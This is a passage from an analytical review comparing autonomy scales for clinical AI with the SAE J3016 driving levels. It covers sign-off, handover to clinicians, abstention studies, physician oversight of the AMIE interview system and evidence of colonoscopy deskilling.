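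The names of Kim levels 2 to 5 follow J3016, but from level 3 upwards the clinician's duties are roughly those of a driver one level lower. At level 3 in a car, the human may stop watching the road, but the clinician at Kim level 3 still monitors both the AI and the patient's situation, a duty like the driver's at level 2. The clinician at Kim level 4 is the fallback, like the human at level 3 in a car. Kim level 5 covers all conditions only "within its defined scope of operation", which sounds more like J3016's level 4 than a system with no limits.

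The Kim level 3 examples, a list of possible diagnoses or a recommended test, change nothing until a clinician acts on them, so they would be level 1 on the Festor ladder. At these levels, the Festor ladder's level rises when the software starts to act on the patient, while the Kim ladder's level rises when the software gives output without being asked. A dosing system that changes doses constantly, but only in response to a fixed trigger, can therefore be high on the Festor ladder and low on the Kim ladder.

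### The step from answering to acting unprompted

*BehaviorSFT* calls the step from level 2 to level 3 a "Behavioral Chasm". The step is difficult because an agent that no longer waits for a request may stay silent about a dangerous laboratory result, or may speak up so often that it interrupts the work. Clinicians who receive many irrelevant warnings learn to dismiss them, a problem known as alert fatigue. How often the agent should speak up depends on the urgency of the case, the level of risk and the role of the person receiving the message.

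This is a plausible account of why proactive systems are hard to design, but the boundary is less clear than the word "chasm" suggests. The ladder places drug interaction warnings at level 1, yet the same paper elsewhere discusses them as a form of proactive behaviour, and they appear without anyone asking for them. Level 2 also includes tasks that start at a preset trigger. The real distinction may be between software that offers information because a fixed rule fired and software that decides for itself whether information is worth offering.

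The experiments give the claim some support. The team turned 6,876 published case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into multiple-choice questions and classed them as reactive, balanced or proactive. Three commercial models, answering by majority vote, scored 98.2% on the reactive questions and 94.3% on the proactive ones. These are F1 scores, which account for both misses and false positives. The models' lowest score was 82.5%, for predicting the next clinical action. Training a small open model to choose between a reactive and a proactive mode before answering raised its proactive score to 96.5%, compared with 95.0% for ordinary training on the same material.

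A gap of about four points is small, but the format probably understates the problem because every item is a multiple-choice question. A model that picks out the missing test when asked what is missing has shown medical knowledge, but it has not decided for itself when to interrupt. The paper acknowledges that its method sometimes intervenes too readily and that its two modes cannot distinguish a polite request for clarification from an urgent warning. A better test of the claim would let an agent follow a patient's record over several days without any questions and count its useful and useless interruptions.

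### The Shujaat ladder

Shujaat's *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also adapts the driving levels, but puts the main boundary between advice and action. At level 1, software highlights findings on an X-ray or fills in charts. At level 2, it produces a recommendation, such as a risk score or a draft design for a crown, which a dentist has to approve before anyone acts on it.

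At level 3 the system carries out a task that the dentist has started. For example, the dentist approves the position and path of an implant, and a robot then guides the procedure along that path, with automatic safety stops. The dentist watches and can interrupt. Shujaat describes this as separating the clinician's intent from their action, since the dentist chooses the goal and the machine does some of the physical work.

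A level 4 system starts and completes a series of steps by itself and refers exceptions to the dentist. It might monitor how a patient's teeth are moving, revise the aligner plan and prepare the new aligners for manufacture. The dentist reviews the work at set points rather than continuously. Shujaat describes such systems as emerging or at the prototype stage.

Level 3 requires a checkpoint before any irreversible step, which gives medicine a partial substitute for the car's safe stop. An implant robot can pause before it drills into bone, when waiting does little harm, and let the dentist confirm the next step. A checkpoint works well for planned procedures with a clear irreversible step. It would help much less in an emergency such as sepsis, where the patient can deteriorate during the pause.

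Reversibility is also part of the operating domain, which Shujaat renames the "clinical operating domain". The domain includes the setting, the type of patient, the procedure, the available imaging, any contraindications and a "reversibility window", presumably the period in which a clinician can still undo or correct an action. Even if two systems work with equal independence, an error in cutting bone is much harder to correct than an error in planning a set of aligners, which a dentist can replace.

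The patient's age can narrow the domain too. Children may have a mixture of milk and adult teeth, they move more during imaging, and a parent or carer usually has to take part in consent. Shujaat suggests that a system suitable for healthy adults may need closer supervision with children, or with older patients who have several illnesses and heal slowly. The J3016 domain includes weather and road type, but has no equivalent of the patient's age.

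Level 5 departs furthest from J3016. The operating domain narrows as the levels rise, from "clearly specified" at level 3 to "narrowly defined" at level 4 and "highly restricted" at level 5, whereas in J3016 it becomes unlimited at level 5. The example is a hypothetical mobile unit that diagnoses and gives simple treatment in remote areas, with people supervising from a distance and reviewing its work afterwards. Under J3016's definitions, this unit would be level 4 at most, because it works only in a limited domain.

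The narrower definition of level 5 is probably more useful for medicine, because a system that works entirely alone on one well-understood task is easier to imagine, and much easier to evaluate, than one that works alone on everything. But "level 5" then means different things in medicine and driving. Shujaat presents the ladder as a conceptual proposal, and nobody had yet checked whether different assessors would give the same system the same level.

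Level 3 is called "conditional" on both the Kim and Shujaat ladders, and a clinician still monitors the system. On the Festor ladder and in J3016, continuous monitoring has stopped by level 3. A clinician who learned one definition and then used a product graded by another might stop monitoring while it is still needed.

### Other schemes for general medicine

A further six-level list appears in the supplement to a paper of April 2026 by Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*. They include it in a review of existing ways to classify intelligent systems and give each level one line and a role:

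- Level 0: a human does everything and the AI has no role.
- Level 1, tool: the AI makes recommendations and a human makes all the decisions.
- Level 2, consultant: the AI has a considerable role, with a human who confirms.
- Level 3, collaborator: the AI works alongside humans.
- Level 4, expert: the AI does the tasks with minor human supervision and guidance.
- Level 5, agent: the AI does everything without human involvement.

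The roles are easy to remember but would be hard to use for grading. "Working alongside humans" does not establish who decides, and a human who makes all the decisions at level 1 is hard to distinguish from one who confirms at level 2. The list also lacks an operating domain and a fallback, the two ideas J3016 mainly uses to define its levels.

Safavi-Naini and colleagues use three modes in their own framework instead. In "monitoring", the AI observes a clinician's reasoning and gives feedback for quality assessment or learning, without directly influencing the current decision. In "augmentation", the AI's output is one input among others, and the human keeps the leading role. In "automation", the AI replaces the human's reasoning at one stage of the decision, and a human checks the result afterwards. "Monitoring" means almost the opposite in J3016, where a driver at level 2 monitors the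 machine.

Other recent schemes also have fewer levels than the driving scale. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) draws on driving and surgical robotics and defines three levels for medical agents. An "assisted" agent answers queries or drafts reports, and a clinician confirms every decision. A "cooperative" agent breaks a task into steps and uses specialised tools on its own initiative, and a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. A "fully autonomous" agent runs the whole process, from checking image quality through diagnosis and reporting to follow-up appointments.

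Even the fully autonomous agent refers exceptions to a human, so in J3016's terms it may be no higher than level 3. The three-level scheme is quicker to apply than the longer ladders, but its top level includes both systems that need a doctor on call and systems that don't. The difference between these was one reason people replaced the old split between assistive and autonomous AI.

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey of tests for medical language models, has four levels: models that provide information, models that transform and combine information, models that support decisions, and agents that work under supervision. The survey is meant to match tests to what a model may do, so it has little need for an unsupervised level. Its level 0 is a model that provides information, whereas level 0 on the Festor, Kim and Shujaat ladders means no AI assistance. *Toward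 Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 article on clinical robots and AI, also uses four categories: low, assistant, task-based and high.

Longer scales based on driving exist for single specialties, including the 2022 proposal *Levels of Autonomous Radiology*. The clearest five-step alternative for medicine as a whole, which is not based on driving, is an appendix to Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the American Medical Association's (AMA) set of codes for describing medical services. The 2022 appendix, *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, divides AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, then divides autonomous AI into three levels, for five steps in all. The editorial panel has since made the definitions more precise but kept the core structure, according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

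Assistive AI identifies relevant information that a physician still has to interpret, as LW Consulting summarises the revised version, and augmentative AI produces a clinically meaningful output such as a risk score. All three autonomous levels involve AI that draws its own conclusions. They differ in what a physician, or another qualified professional, must do next:

- At level I, the AI offers a diagnosis or options for treatment, and a physician has to act before anyone implements them.
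- At level II, the AI initiates the diagnosis or treatment option and gives the physician an alert or a chance to override it. Some cases may still need the physician's action.
- At level III, the AI initiates treatment, and a physician who disagrees has to take the initiative to contest it.

A simple way to apply these levels is to ask what happens if the physician does nothing. At level I, the patient is not treated on the basis of the AI's conclusion, while at level III the treatment goes ahead. Level II is harder to identify because the physician's action is only sometimes necessary. The same test would help to separate levels 1 and 2 on the Festor ladder, where a human may physically give the drug at either level.

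The AMA uses "autonomous" much more broadly than most. It applies the word to software that reaches its own conclusion, whereas Festor and colleagues reserve "true autonomy" for software that acts without continuous supervision. An AMA level I system cannot treat anyone unless a physician acts, and on the Festor ladder it would count as advice, at level 1.

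## Who gathers the data, interprets it, recommends and signs off at each level?

The ladders give each system a single level, but a clinical decision has several parts, and a hospital can hand each one to an AI separately. *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, a study of intensive care, grades tasks individually. It proposes level 2, partial automation, for diagnosis and prescribing treatment, and level 3 for analysing medical data. The researchers thought people could keep their freedom to decide in the level 2 tasks but might lose some of it in data analysis.

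The table below splits the Bitterman, Festor and Kim ladders by function in the same way. Each entry gives the level at which the AI takes on all or part of that function.

| Function | Bitterman ladder (1–5) | Festor ladder (0–4) | Kim ladder (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gathering | Not specified; AI displays existing data from level 1 | Not specified; AI works on existing data from level 1 | Fetches records on request at level 2; recommends tests at level 3; does all of it at level 5 |
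| Interpretation | Level 2 with a clinician checking; level 3 without | Level 1 alongside the clinician's own judgement; level 3 without continuous checking | Level 2 for single tasks on request; level 3 for diagnoses, with a clinician monitoring; level 4 mostly alone |
| Recommendation | Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 3, and arguably level 2 if a clinician asks |
| Sign-off | Level 3 | Level 3; at level 2 a clinician signs off by not objecting | Level 4; "some decisions" at level 3 |

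### The least specified function

Data gathering includes taking a history, examining the patient and ordering tests, and the ladders cover it least of the four tasks. One of the Bitterman determinants is who monitors medical events, but watching a blood pressure trace is different from deciding that the patient needs another blood test. On the Festor ladder, the AI starts work once the data have arrived. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that a program treating sepsis has an incomplete picture of the patient. One remedy is to order another test, but none of their levels covers an AI that does so. The closest is the level 3 system, which asks a human for input.

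In the more detailed Kim ladder, the AI can retrieve a patient's history from the record at level 2 and recommend the next test at level 3, but no level includes questioning the patient. *BehaviorSFT* treats asking clarifying questions as one form of proactive behaviour, which would suggest level 3. But a chatbot that works through a fixed list of questions in a waiting room is hardly proactive, and no other level fits it better.

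The Festor ladder also defines interpretation poorly. Level 1 is for an AI that suggests decisions, but the stroke detector at that level only reports a finding. The Bitterman ladder can at least separate software that displays data from software that gives advice.

### Does sign-off separate the levels?

The most important boundary on each ladder is where sign-off passes to the AI. This happens between levels 2 and 3 on the Bitterman and Festor ladders, and between levels 3 and 4 on the Kim ladder. But of the thirteen steps between neighbouring levels across the three ladders, sign-off clearly changes hands at only these three. It changes partly, or in form, at two more, between Festor levels 1 and 2 and between Kim levels 2 and 3.

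The other eight steps depend on something other than who signs off. At the lower steps, the AI starts to display, summarise or recommend. The higher steps change whether a clinician is on standby or how wide the operating domain is, and neither is a function in the decision. Knowing only who signs off therefore shows which part of a ladder a system belongs to, but usually not its level.

Festor level 2 also shows that sign-off can take more than one form. In the short definition, "AI makes decisions" at this level under permanent human oversight, but in the same table Festor and colleagues assign the final decision to the human. These entries are consistent only if a clinician can make a decision final by watching it and not objecting. The Shujaat ladder, in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, avoids this ambiguity by listing decision authority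 and oversight in separate columns and requiring explicit approval at level 2.

### One patient on three ladders

Suppose a hospital patient has suspected sepsis, and intravenous fluids have not raised her blood pressure enough. She needs a vasopressor, and somebody has to set the dose and keep adjusting it. A bedside monitor measures her blood pressure, a nurse draws blood and records her urine output, and a doctor decides which tests to order.

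Neither the Bitterman nor the Festor ladder gives the AI the job of collecting readings, so the monitor and the staff do it at every level of both. On the Kim ladder they do it from level 0 to level 4, though the AI can fetch earlier results starting at level 2 and recommend a test starting at level 3. The rest of the decision works roughly as follows.

| Level | Bitterman ladder | Festor ladder | Kim ladder |
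|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No such level | Doctor judges the readings, chooses the dose and orders it | Doctor judges the readings, chooses the dose and orders it |
| 1 | AI displays the trend; doctor judges it, chooses the dose and orders it | AI proposes a dose; doctor judges the readings, may ignore the proposal, and gives the final order | AI warns that the pressure has crossed a fixed limit; doctor judges the readings, chooses the dose and orders it |
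| 2 | AI judges the readings and proposes a dose; doctor's order makes it final | AI judges the readings and changes the dose; doctor watches throughout and makes it final by letting it stand | AI summarises the readings on request; doctor judges them, chooses the dose and orders it |
| 3 | AI judges the readings and sets the dose, which is final; doctor is on standby | AI judges the readings and sets the dose, which is final unless the AI asks for help | AI judges the readings and proposes a dose unasked; doctor monitors AI and patient, and gives the final order |
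| 4 | AI judges the readings and sets the dose; no doctor is on standby | AI judges the readings and sets the dose; no doctor is on standby | AI judges the readings and changes the dose within set limits; doctor handles the exceptions |
| 5 | As at level 4, for any patient in any hospital | No such level | AI collects the readings, judges them and sets the dose, anywhere within its scope |

The row for level 2 contains a proposed dose, a dose already flowing into the patient, and a summary of laboratory results.

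At Festor level 2, nobody signs anything, so there is no order to file. If the AI raises the dose while the doctor is looking at another patient's chart, the new dose stands, and under the ladder's definitions the human has made the final decision. This is reasonable only while the doctor is watching. A hospital that wanted evidence of sign-off would need to record that someone was at the screen.

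Level 2 on the Kim ladder has a different problem. Its definition depends on who started the exchange, but *BehaviorSFT* classifies its test questions by how much judgement the answer needs. If a doctor asks the AI what dose it would give, the answer is reactive, so it belongs at level 2. However, *BehaviorSFT* counts predicting the next clinical action as a proactive task, even though somebody has asked for the prediction. On that view, proposing a dose belongs at level 3 whether or not the doctor asked for it.

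At Kim level 4, the AI adjusts the dose "within set parameters". If the doctor sets these parameters, the doctor approves a range once, in advance, and the AI picks each dose within it, much as a nurse may adjust an infusion under a doctor's standing order.

The closed-loop sedation systems at Festor level 2 also work towards a target that the anaesthetist sets beforehand. Advance approval can therefore occur at level 2 on one scale and level 4 on another. The two cases differ in who does the monitoring after approval.

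### The ladders in J3016's terms

The driving levels largely avoid these problems because they depend on who acts, who watches and who is the fallback, rather than on who makes the "final decision". The same three questions put all three medical ladders on a common scale. The matches below are an interpretation of each ladder's wording, and the ladders' designers might dispute some of them.

| Driving level | Who acts | Who watches | Who is the fallback | Bitterman | Festor | Kim |
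|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 1 | Human and system | Human | Human | None | None | None |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | None | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | System | System | Human | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4, limited domain | System | System | System | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5, unlimited domain | System | System | System | 5 | None | None |

Clinical AI that only gives advice matches driving level 0. A recommended vasopressor dose informs the clinician but changes nothing by itself, like the car warnings that SAE International places at that level.

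A doctor who receives a recommended dose from an AI that monitors the patient still has to judge the readings and write the order. Driver-assistance features work the same way. J3016 counts monitoring the road as part of driving, but a blind-spot warning also monitors the road and leaves the driver's job unchanged.

The match between clinical and driving levels is based on duties and doesn't account for the software's influence on decisions. An advisory program would still be at driving level 0 even if busy doctors accepted every dose it proposed. Bitterman levels 1 and 2 both correspond to driving level 0, although the difference between displaying a trend and recommending a dose matters a great deal in the clinic. For advisory software, which makes up much of clinical AI, the medical scales are more informative than J3016.

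Festor levels 2 and 3 match driving levels 2 and 3, with nearly the same human duties on both scales. The match is weaker in one version of Festor level 2, where a person gives each dose the AI recommends. Under J3016's definitions, a human who turns the wheel on a machine's instructions is still steering, so this version fits driving level 2 only if the person giving the dose counts as part of the delivery mechanism, like a pump.

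Driving level 1 has no clear medical counterpart because medicine has no fixed list of what the job consists of. J3016 has such a list for driving, so a car that controls only its speed is clearly doing part of the job. An AI that controls the vasopressor while a doctor manages the fluids could be at driving level 2 if the task is vasopressor dosing, or level 1 if the task is restoring the patient's circulation. The human watches in both cases, so the choice makes little difference to safety, but how the task is defined affects the whole comparison between driving and medical levels.

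**Kim level 3 matches driving level 2.** The clinician must still monitor the AI and the patient, and notice without help when a case has moved outside the AI's operating domain.

The AI's side of the match is less certain. The ladder's examples are all suggestions, and a system that only made suggestions would be at driving level 0. But the definition also allows the AI to "make some decisions" and handle some changing aspects of the task, and a system that did so would reach driving level 2. Kim level 3 therefore matches driving level 2 at most.

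Kim level 4 matches driving level 3 because the clinician is mainly the fallback. SAE International puts a driving feature at level 3 if it occasionally relies on a remote person to serve as the fallback, even if the company that built it would like to call it level 4. A doctor who covers several AI-managed patients from another room is in much the same position as that remote person.

One exception is a driverless car that stops for an object in its lane, requests a remote worker's help identifying it, and drives on once the worker reports that it is an empty bag. The car stays at level 4 because the worker gives information while the car does all the driving. Similarly, an AI that could keep a patient stable by itself while it waited for a doctor's advice might qualify as driving level 4.

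Bitterman level 4 and Festor level 4 match driving level 4 only if the system can keep the patient safe by itself. In both descriptions, no human backup is available, but that doesn't guarantee that the system can keep the patient safe. A vasopressor controller with no doctor on call and no safe state to revert to would have no fallback, and J3016 has no level for such a system.

### What "level 3" tells a reader

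On all three ladders, a level 3 system does more than display data, and a clinician still has some role. Readers can infer little else from the number unless they know which ladder it comes from. A level 3 dosing system might already have changed the vasopressor dose, or it might need a doctor to write the order. The doctor might be free to leave the bedside or might have to keep watching. The number also doesn't indicate who took the history or chose the tests.

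Of the three ladders, only Kim's differs from the driving scale at level 3. Bitterman level 3 and Festor level 3 both match driving level 3, so a reader who knows that a system was graded on one of these two can expect the AI to act and a clinician to be on standby. Until staff know which ladder a supplier used, the cautious course is to monitor a level 3 system continuously, because a missed error could harm the patient, which is much worse than losing time to unnecessary monitoring.

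### When the AI takes the history and a physician signs off

Google tested a very uneven division of labour with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language-model system that interviews patients by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a version called guardrailed AMIE, which interviews the patient on its own but may not give that patient individual medical advice, including diagnoses and any recommended treatment, test, referral or lifestyle change.

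The interview has three phases. The AI first takes a general history. It then draws up a list of possible diagnoses, which the patient does not see, and asks questions to help tell them apart. Finally, it summarises what it has learned, asks the patient to correct any mistakes, and explains that a physician will review the conversation. A separate AI component checks every message before the patient sees it and tries up to three times to rewrite any message that contains advice.

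After the interview, the system writes a clinical note with the patient's account, the measurable findings, an assessment and a plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient the probable diagnosis and the next steps. A primary care physician reads the note alongside the full transcript, makes any necessary edits, and then either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Vedadi and colleagues call this oversight asynchronous because it doesn't have to happen while the patient is online.

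The study tested the arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. The actors went through each scenario three times: once with guardrailed AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 early-career physicians, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants worked under the same ban on advice as AMIE and wrote their own notes. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing whether a human or the AI had conducted the interview. A further 19 physicians then graded the results.

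| Result | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Draft messages accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Favourable grade for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
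| Cases where the reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnoses | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80% |

Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. The consultation times come from an earlier AMIE study, so the two were not measured side by side. Reviewing AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human interviewers' cases, probably because AMIE's notes were wordier.

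These figures are weak evidence that the AI interviews patients better than clinicians do. The consultations were simulated and text-only, and the clinicians had no training in the unusual task of interviewing a patient while withholding all advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians. The study is stronger evidence that an AI can take a history while a physician keeps control of the advice, at least when the patients are actors.

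The results for sign-off are less reassuring. The reviewing physicians believed that about 40% of the sections they read, across all three groups, needed editing for a clinically significant reason. Yet their edits to AMIE's notes rarely improved the diagnoses and made them worse in 21.7% of cases. The graders rated the reviewer's decision favourably in only half of the AMIE cases, and they usually complained about the editing.

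Some of this may be disagreement about what a good note looks like. For example, the reviewers often cut AMIE's long justifications, which the graders may have valued. Even so, a physician's signature established who had authority over the advice but did not reliably make the diagnosis more accurate.

Guardrailed AMIE takes the patient's history alone and drafts the interpretation and recommendation, but only the physician signs off. AMIE may ask questions but may not order tests, because the ban on giving advice covers them. One early-career physician broke this rule by telling a patient that blood work was on its way. The distinction between gathering data and giving advice is not always clear. AMIE once told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which is a request for data and arguably also advice.

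The ladders largely miss this pattern. Guardrailed AMIE would be at Bitterman level 2, because a physician must approve its recommendation. It would be at Festor level 1, but the fit is poor because a team at that level should be able to carry on without the AI, and a physician who has never spoken to the patient would have to start the consultation again. *BehaviorSFT* places the original AMIE, which had no ban on giving advice, at about Kim level 3. The guardrailed version is at level 0 in J3016's terms, along with blind-spot warnings, although it conducts a whole medical interview with no clinician present.

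Someone could watch the interview. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat system from the telehealth company Alan, in which a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. This arrangement requires a doctor to be available during every chat, which asynchronous review avoids.

Avoiding it makes the physician who signs off dependent on the questions the AI asked. The scenarios came with lists of warning symptoms worth asking about. AMIE covered 64.2% of them and the two human groups covered 40.0% and 51.7%, though even a good clinician would not normally ask about every one. In one case, AMIE's note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and, as a result, treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer can catch an error like that if the symptom is in the transcript. If the AI never asked about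 the symptom and the patient never mentioned it, the physician would have to suspect that something was missing and arrange a follow-up consultation to ask.

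## How does the AI hand a case back to a clinician?

In a handover, a clinician takes over a decision at the AI's request. Handovers matter most when the clinician is on standby but no longer watching, which is level 3 on the Bitterman and Festor ladders and level 4 on the Kim and Shujaat ladders.

Suppose an AI is adjusting a septic patient's vasopressor overnight, and her blood pressure stops responding. The AI has to detect the problem and alert a doctor, who may be on another ward. The doctor has to understand the case, including what the AI has done over the past few hours, before choosing a dose. The pump is still running during this time, so something also has to keep the patient safe until the doctor decides.

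### What the ladders require at each step

| Step | Bitterman | Festor | Kim | Shujaat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | Not specified | AI must recognise when its output may be wrong | The trigger is a case that the AI cannot handle or that leaves its operating domain | AI must identify exceptions |
| Alerting someone | Built-in alerts | AI asks for human input | Not specified | Structured escalation protocol |
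| Taking in the case | Available backup; simulation training for system failures | Human delay must be acceptable for the task | Clinician acts as the fallback | Audit log of the AI's actions |
| Keeping the patient safe meanwhile | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Developers should state the "fallback behavior" |
| Time limit | None | None | None | None |

Only Festor and colleagues make self-assessment a condition of level 3. The system must be "uncertainty-aware", so a dosing program that never flags uncertainty does not qualify, however accurate it is. They don't specify what share of its errors the system must detect.

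The Kim ladder in *BehaviorSFT* adds a different trigger for handing back a case, which is that the case falls outside the AI's operating domain. An AI tested only on adults may be quite certain about a dose for a 12-year-old. A measure of uncertainty could miss that problem, but a check of the patient's age would catch it, so a system probably needs both. At level 4, the ladder does not require the clinician to keep watching or the AI to raise an alert, so it is unclear who would notice that a case was outside the domain. The clinician may also be overseeing several patients, and a fault in the laboratory's data feed could make the AI hand them all back at once.

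Bitterman, Aerts and Mak wanted alerts mainly to keep clinicians engaged and aware when they are less involved. Such an alert can come before anything goes wrong, and a doctor who already knows the patient's condition should be able to take over faster.

The audit log on the Shujaat ladder is presumably for later review, but a newly arrived doctor could also use it to see what the AI has done. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* comes closest to covering the wait for the doctor, because it calls for a statement of the system's fallback behaviour.

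None of the four ladders gives a time limit, whereas J3016 sets a minimum of several seconds for a level 3 car. No single limit would suit every treatment, but developers could work one out for each product by adding up the time each step takes. If it takes one minute to detect the problem, three to reach a doctor, five to read the case and one to change the dose, the patient has to stay safe for ten minutes without a new decision. If that isn't certain, the hospital needs a doctor nearer the bed, or the system needs a safer way to wait, such as staying within a dose range that a doctor approved in advance.

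### The trade-off between workload and missed errors

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, 40 of them wrong, and hands a case to a clinician whenever its uncertainty flag fires. The flag catches 80% of the wrong decisions, which is 32, and also fires on 5% of the 960 right ones, which is 48. Clinicians therefore receive 80 handovers, of which 32 are necessary. The other 8 wrong decisions go ahead without being handed to a clinician.

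| Wrong decisions flagged | Right decisions flagged | Handovers | Necessary handovers | Errors nobody is asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 80 | 32 | 8 |
| 95% | 5% | 86 | 38 | 2 |
| 95% | 15% | 182 | 38 | 2 |

Developers usually can't raise the catch rate without also raising false alarms. The simplest way to catch more errors is to flag decisions at a lower level of uncertainty, which also flags more correct decisions. If false alarms stayed the same, raising the catch rate to 95% would add six handovers and catch six more errors. If false alarms rise to 15%, as in the last row, clinicians take on 102 extra handovers to catch the same six errors, or 17 for each one. That may be worthwhile for decisions about a potentially lethal drug but not for decisions about a follow-up appointment.

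A more accurate AI can also make each handover less informative. If only 10 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong and the flag works as it did at first, clinicians receive about 58 handovers and only 8 are necessary, or one in seven compared with two in five before. Patients are better off, but clinicians have more reason to expect each handover to be a false alarm.

### Does medical AI know when to defer?

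Recent tests of language models suggest that a catch rate of 80% may be optimistic. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models multiple-choice medical questions in which they had replaced the correct answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". Choosing any of these would have avoided an error.

On difficult real cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, GPT-5.2 was given three wrong answers and one option for rejecting them. It chose that option about half the time when it was worded "None of the Above", in 25% of cases when it was "I don't know", and in 20% when it was "I need assistance". Otherwise it picked a wrong answer. The wording closest to a handover request therefore worked worst. With a catch rate of 20%, the system in the calculation would flag only 8 of its 40 errors. This comparison is rough because a working system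 doesn't usually choose from a list with no right answer.

GPT-5.2 was the state of the art when Guo and colleagues ran the tests, and newer models may do better. But greater capability did not solve the problem within the study. Larger Gemma and Llama models were better at finding the right answer when it was present, but the gap between that ability and their ability to reject wrong answers grew with size. Asking the models to reason step by step improved abstention by only 2.4 percentage points on the real cases.

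In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) deleted details that a model needed to answer exam questions, and in some versions they added an option to abstain. Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Adding the option to abstain raised the models' measured uncertainty far more than deleting the details did. This is worrying for handover, since a useful flag should respond mainly to what is missing from the patient's record.

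The decision to ask for help can be made outside the model. Machcha and colleagues also used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's probabilities into a list of plausible answers. They first ran each model on questions with known answers to find the cut-off at which the list would contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. On new questions, a longer list meant more uncertainty.

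Suppose the cut-off keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives pneumonia 85%, the list has one entry and the system proceeds. If it gives pneumonia 45% and heart failure 40%, both stay on the list and the system hands the case to a clinician. List length tracked accuracy in the experiments, so it is a promising signal. But the 90% figure is an average over cases like those used to set the cut-off. It is not guaranteed for a patient outside the operating domain, so the age check is still necessary.

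A good test of a system's deferrals is whether errors are more common among the cases it hands over than among those it keeps. How often it defers is a poor measure. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and models graded written answers to clinical questions. The physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder, while the two models whose grades were closest to theirs never abstained. But a model that abstained at the physicians' rate could still pick the wrong cases.

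Some uncertain cases don't need a handover. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates asking for more information about the patient from transferring the case to a clinician. If the AI lacks only a recent weight, a nurse can supply it and the AI can continue. None of the ladders makes this distinction, although it could spare doctors some of the 80 handovers in the calculation.

### What happens after the AI defers

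The calculation also assumes that a clinician gets every transferred case right. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes a relevant experiment with 259 clinicians. The AI estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from X-rays, laboratory results and other patient data. Clinicians worked without it, with all its predictions, or with a version that withheld predictions likely to do harm.

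Withholding those predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but increased false negatives. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), which cites the experiment, reports that clinicians who learned that the model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model.

Clinicians may have missed these diagnoses because they took the abstention as a weak sign that nothing was wrong. If so, a handover message should give the reason for the request and point to the finding that needs attention. "The blood pressure has not responded to three dose increases" is more useful to a doctor than "low confidence". The experiment did not test such messages, so whether they would prevent the missed diagnoses is unknown.

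### Can clinicians keep the skill to take over?

A clinician on standby may rarely do the task that the AI hands back. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak recognised that AI could improve clinicians' skill by training them, or weaken it by depriving them of practice and dulling their attention. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

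*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was used. The study covered examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

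The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. With AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, not significantly different from the rate before its introduction. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors were not clearly missing more of the most worrying growths.

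Critics had good reasons for caution. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London noted that the study covered only one AI system. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged most of these problems. They added that the large falls at the two centres with the highest starting rates could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

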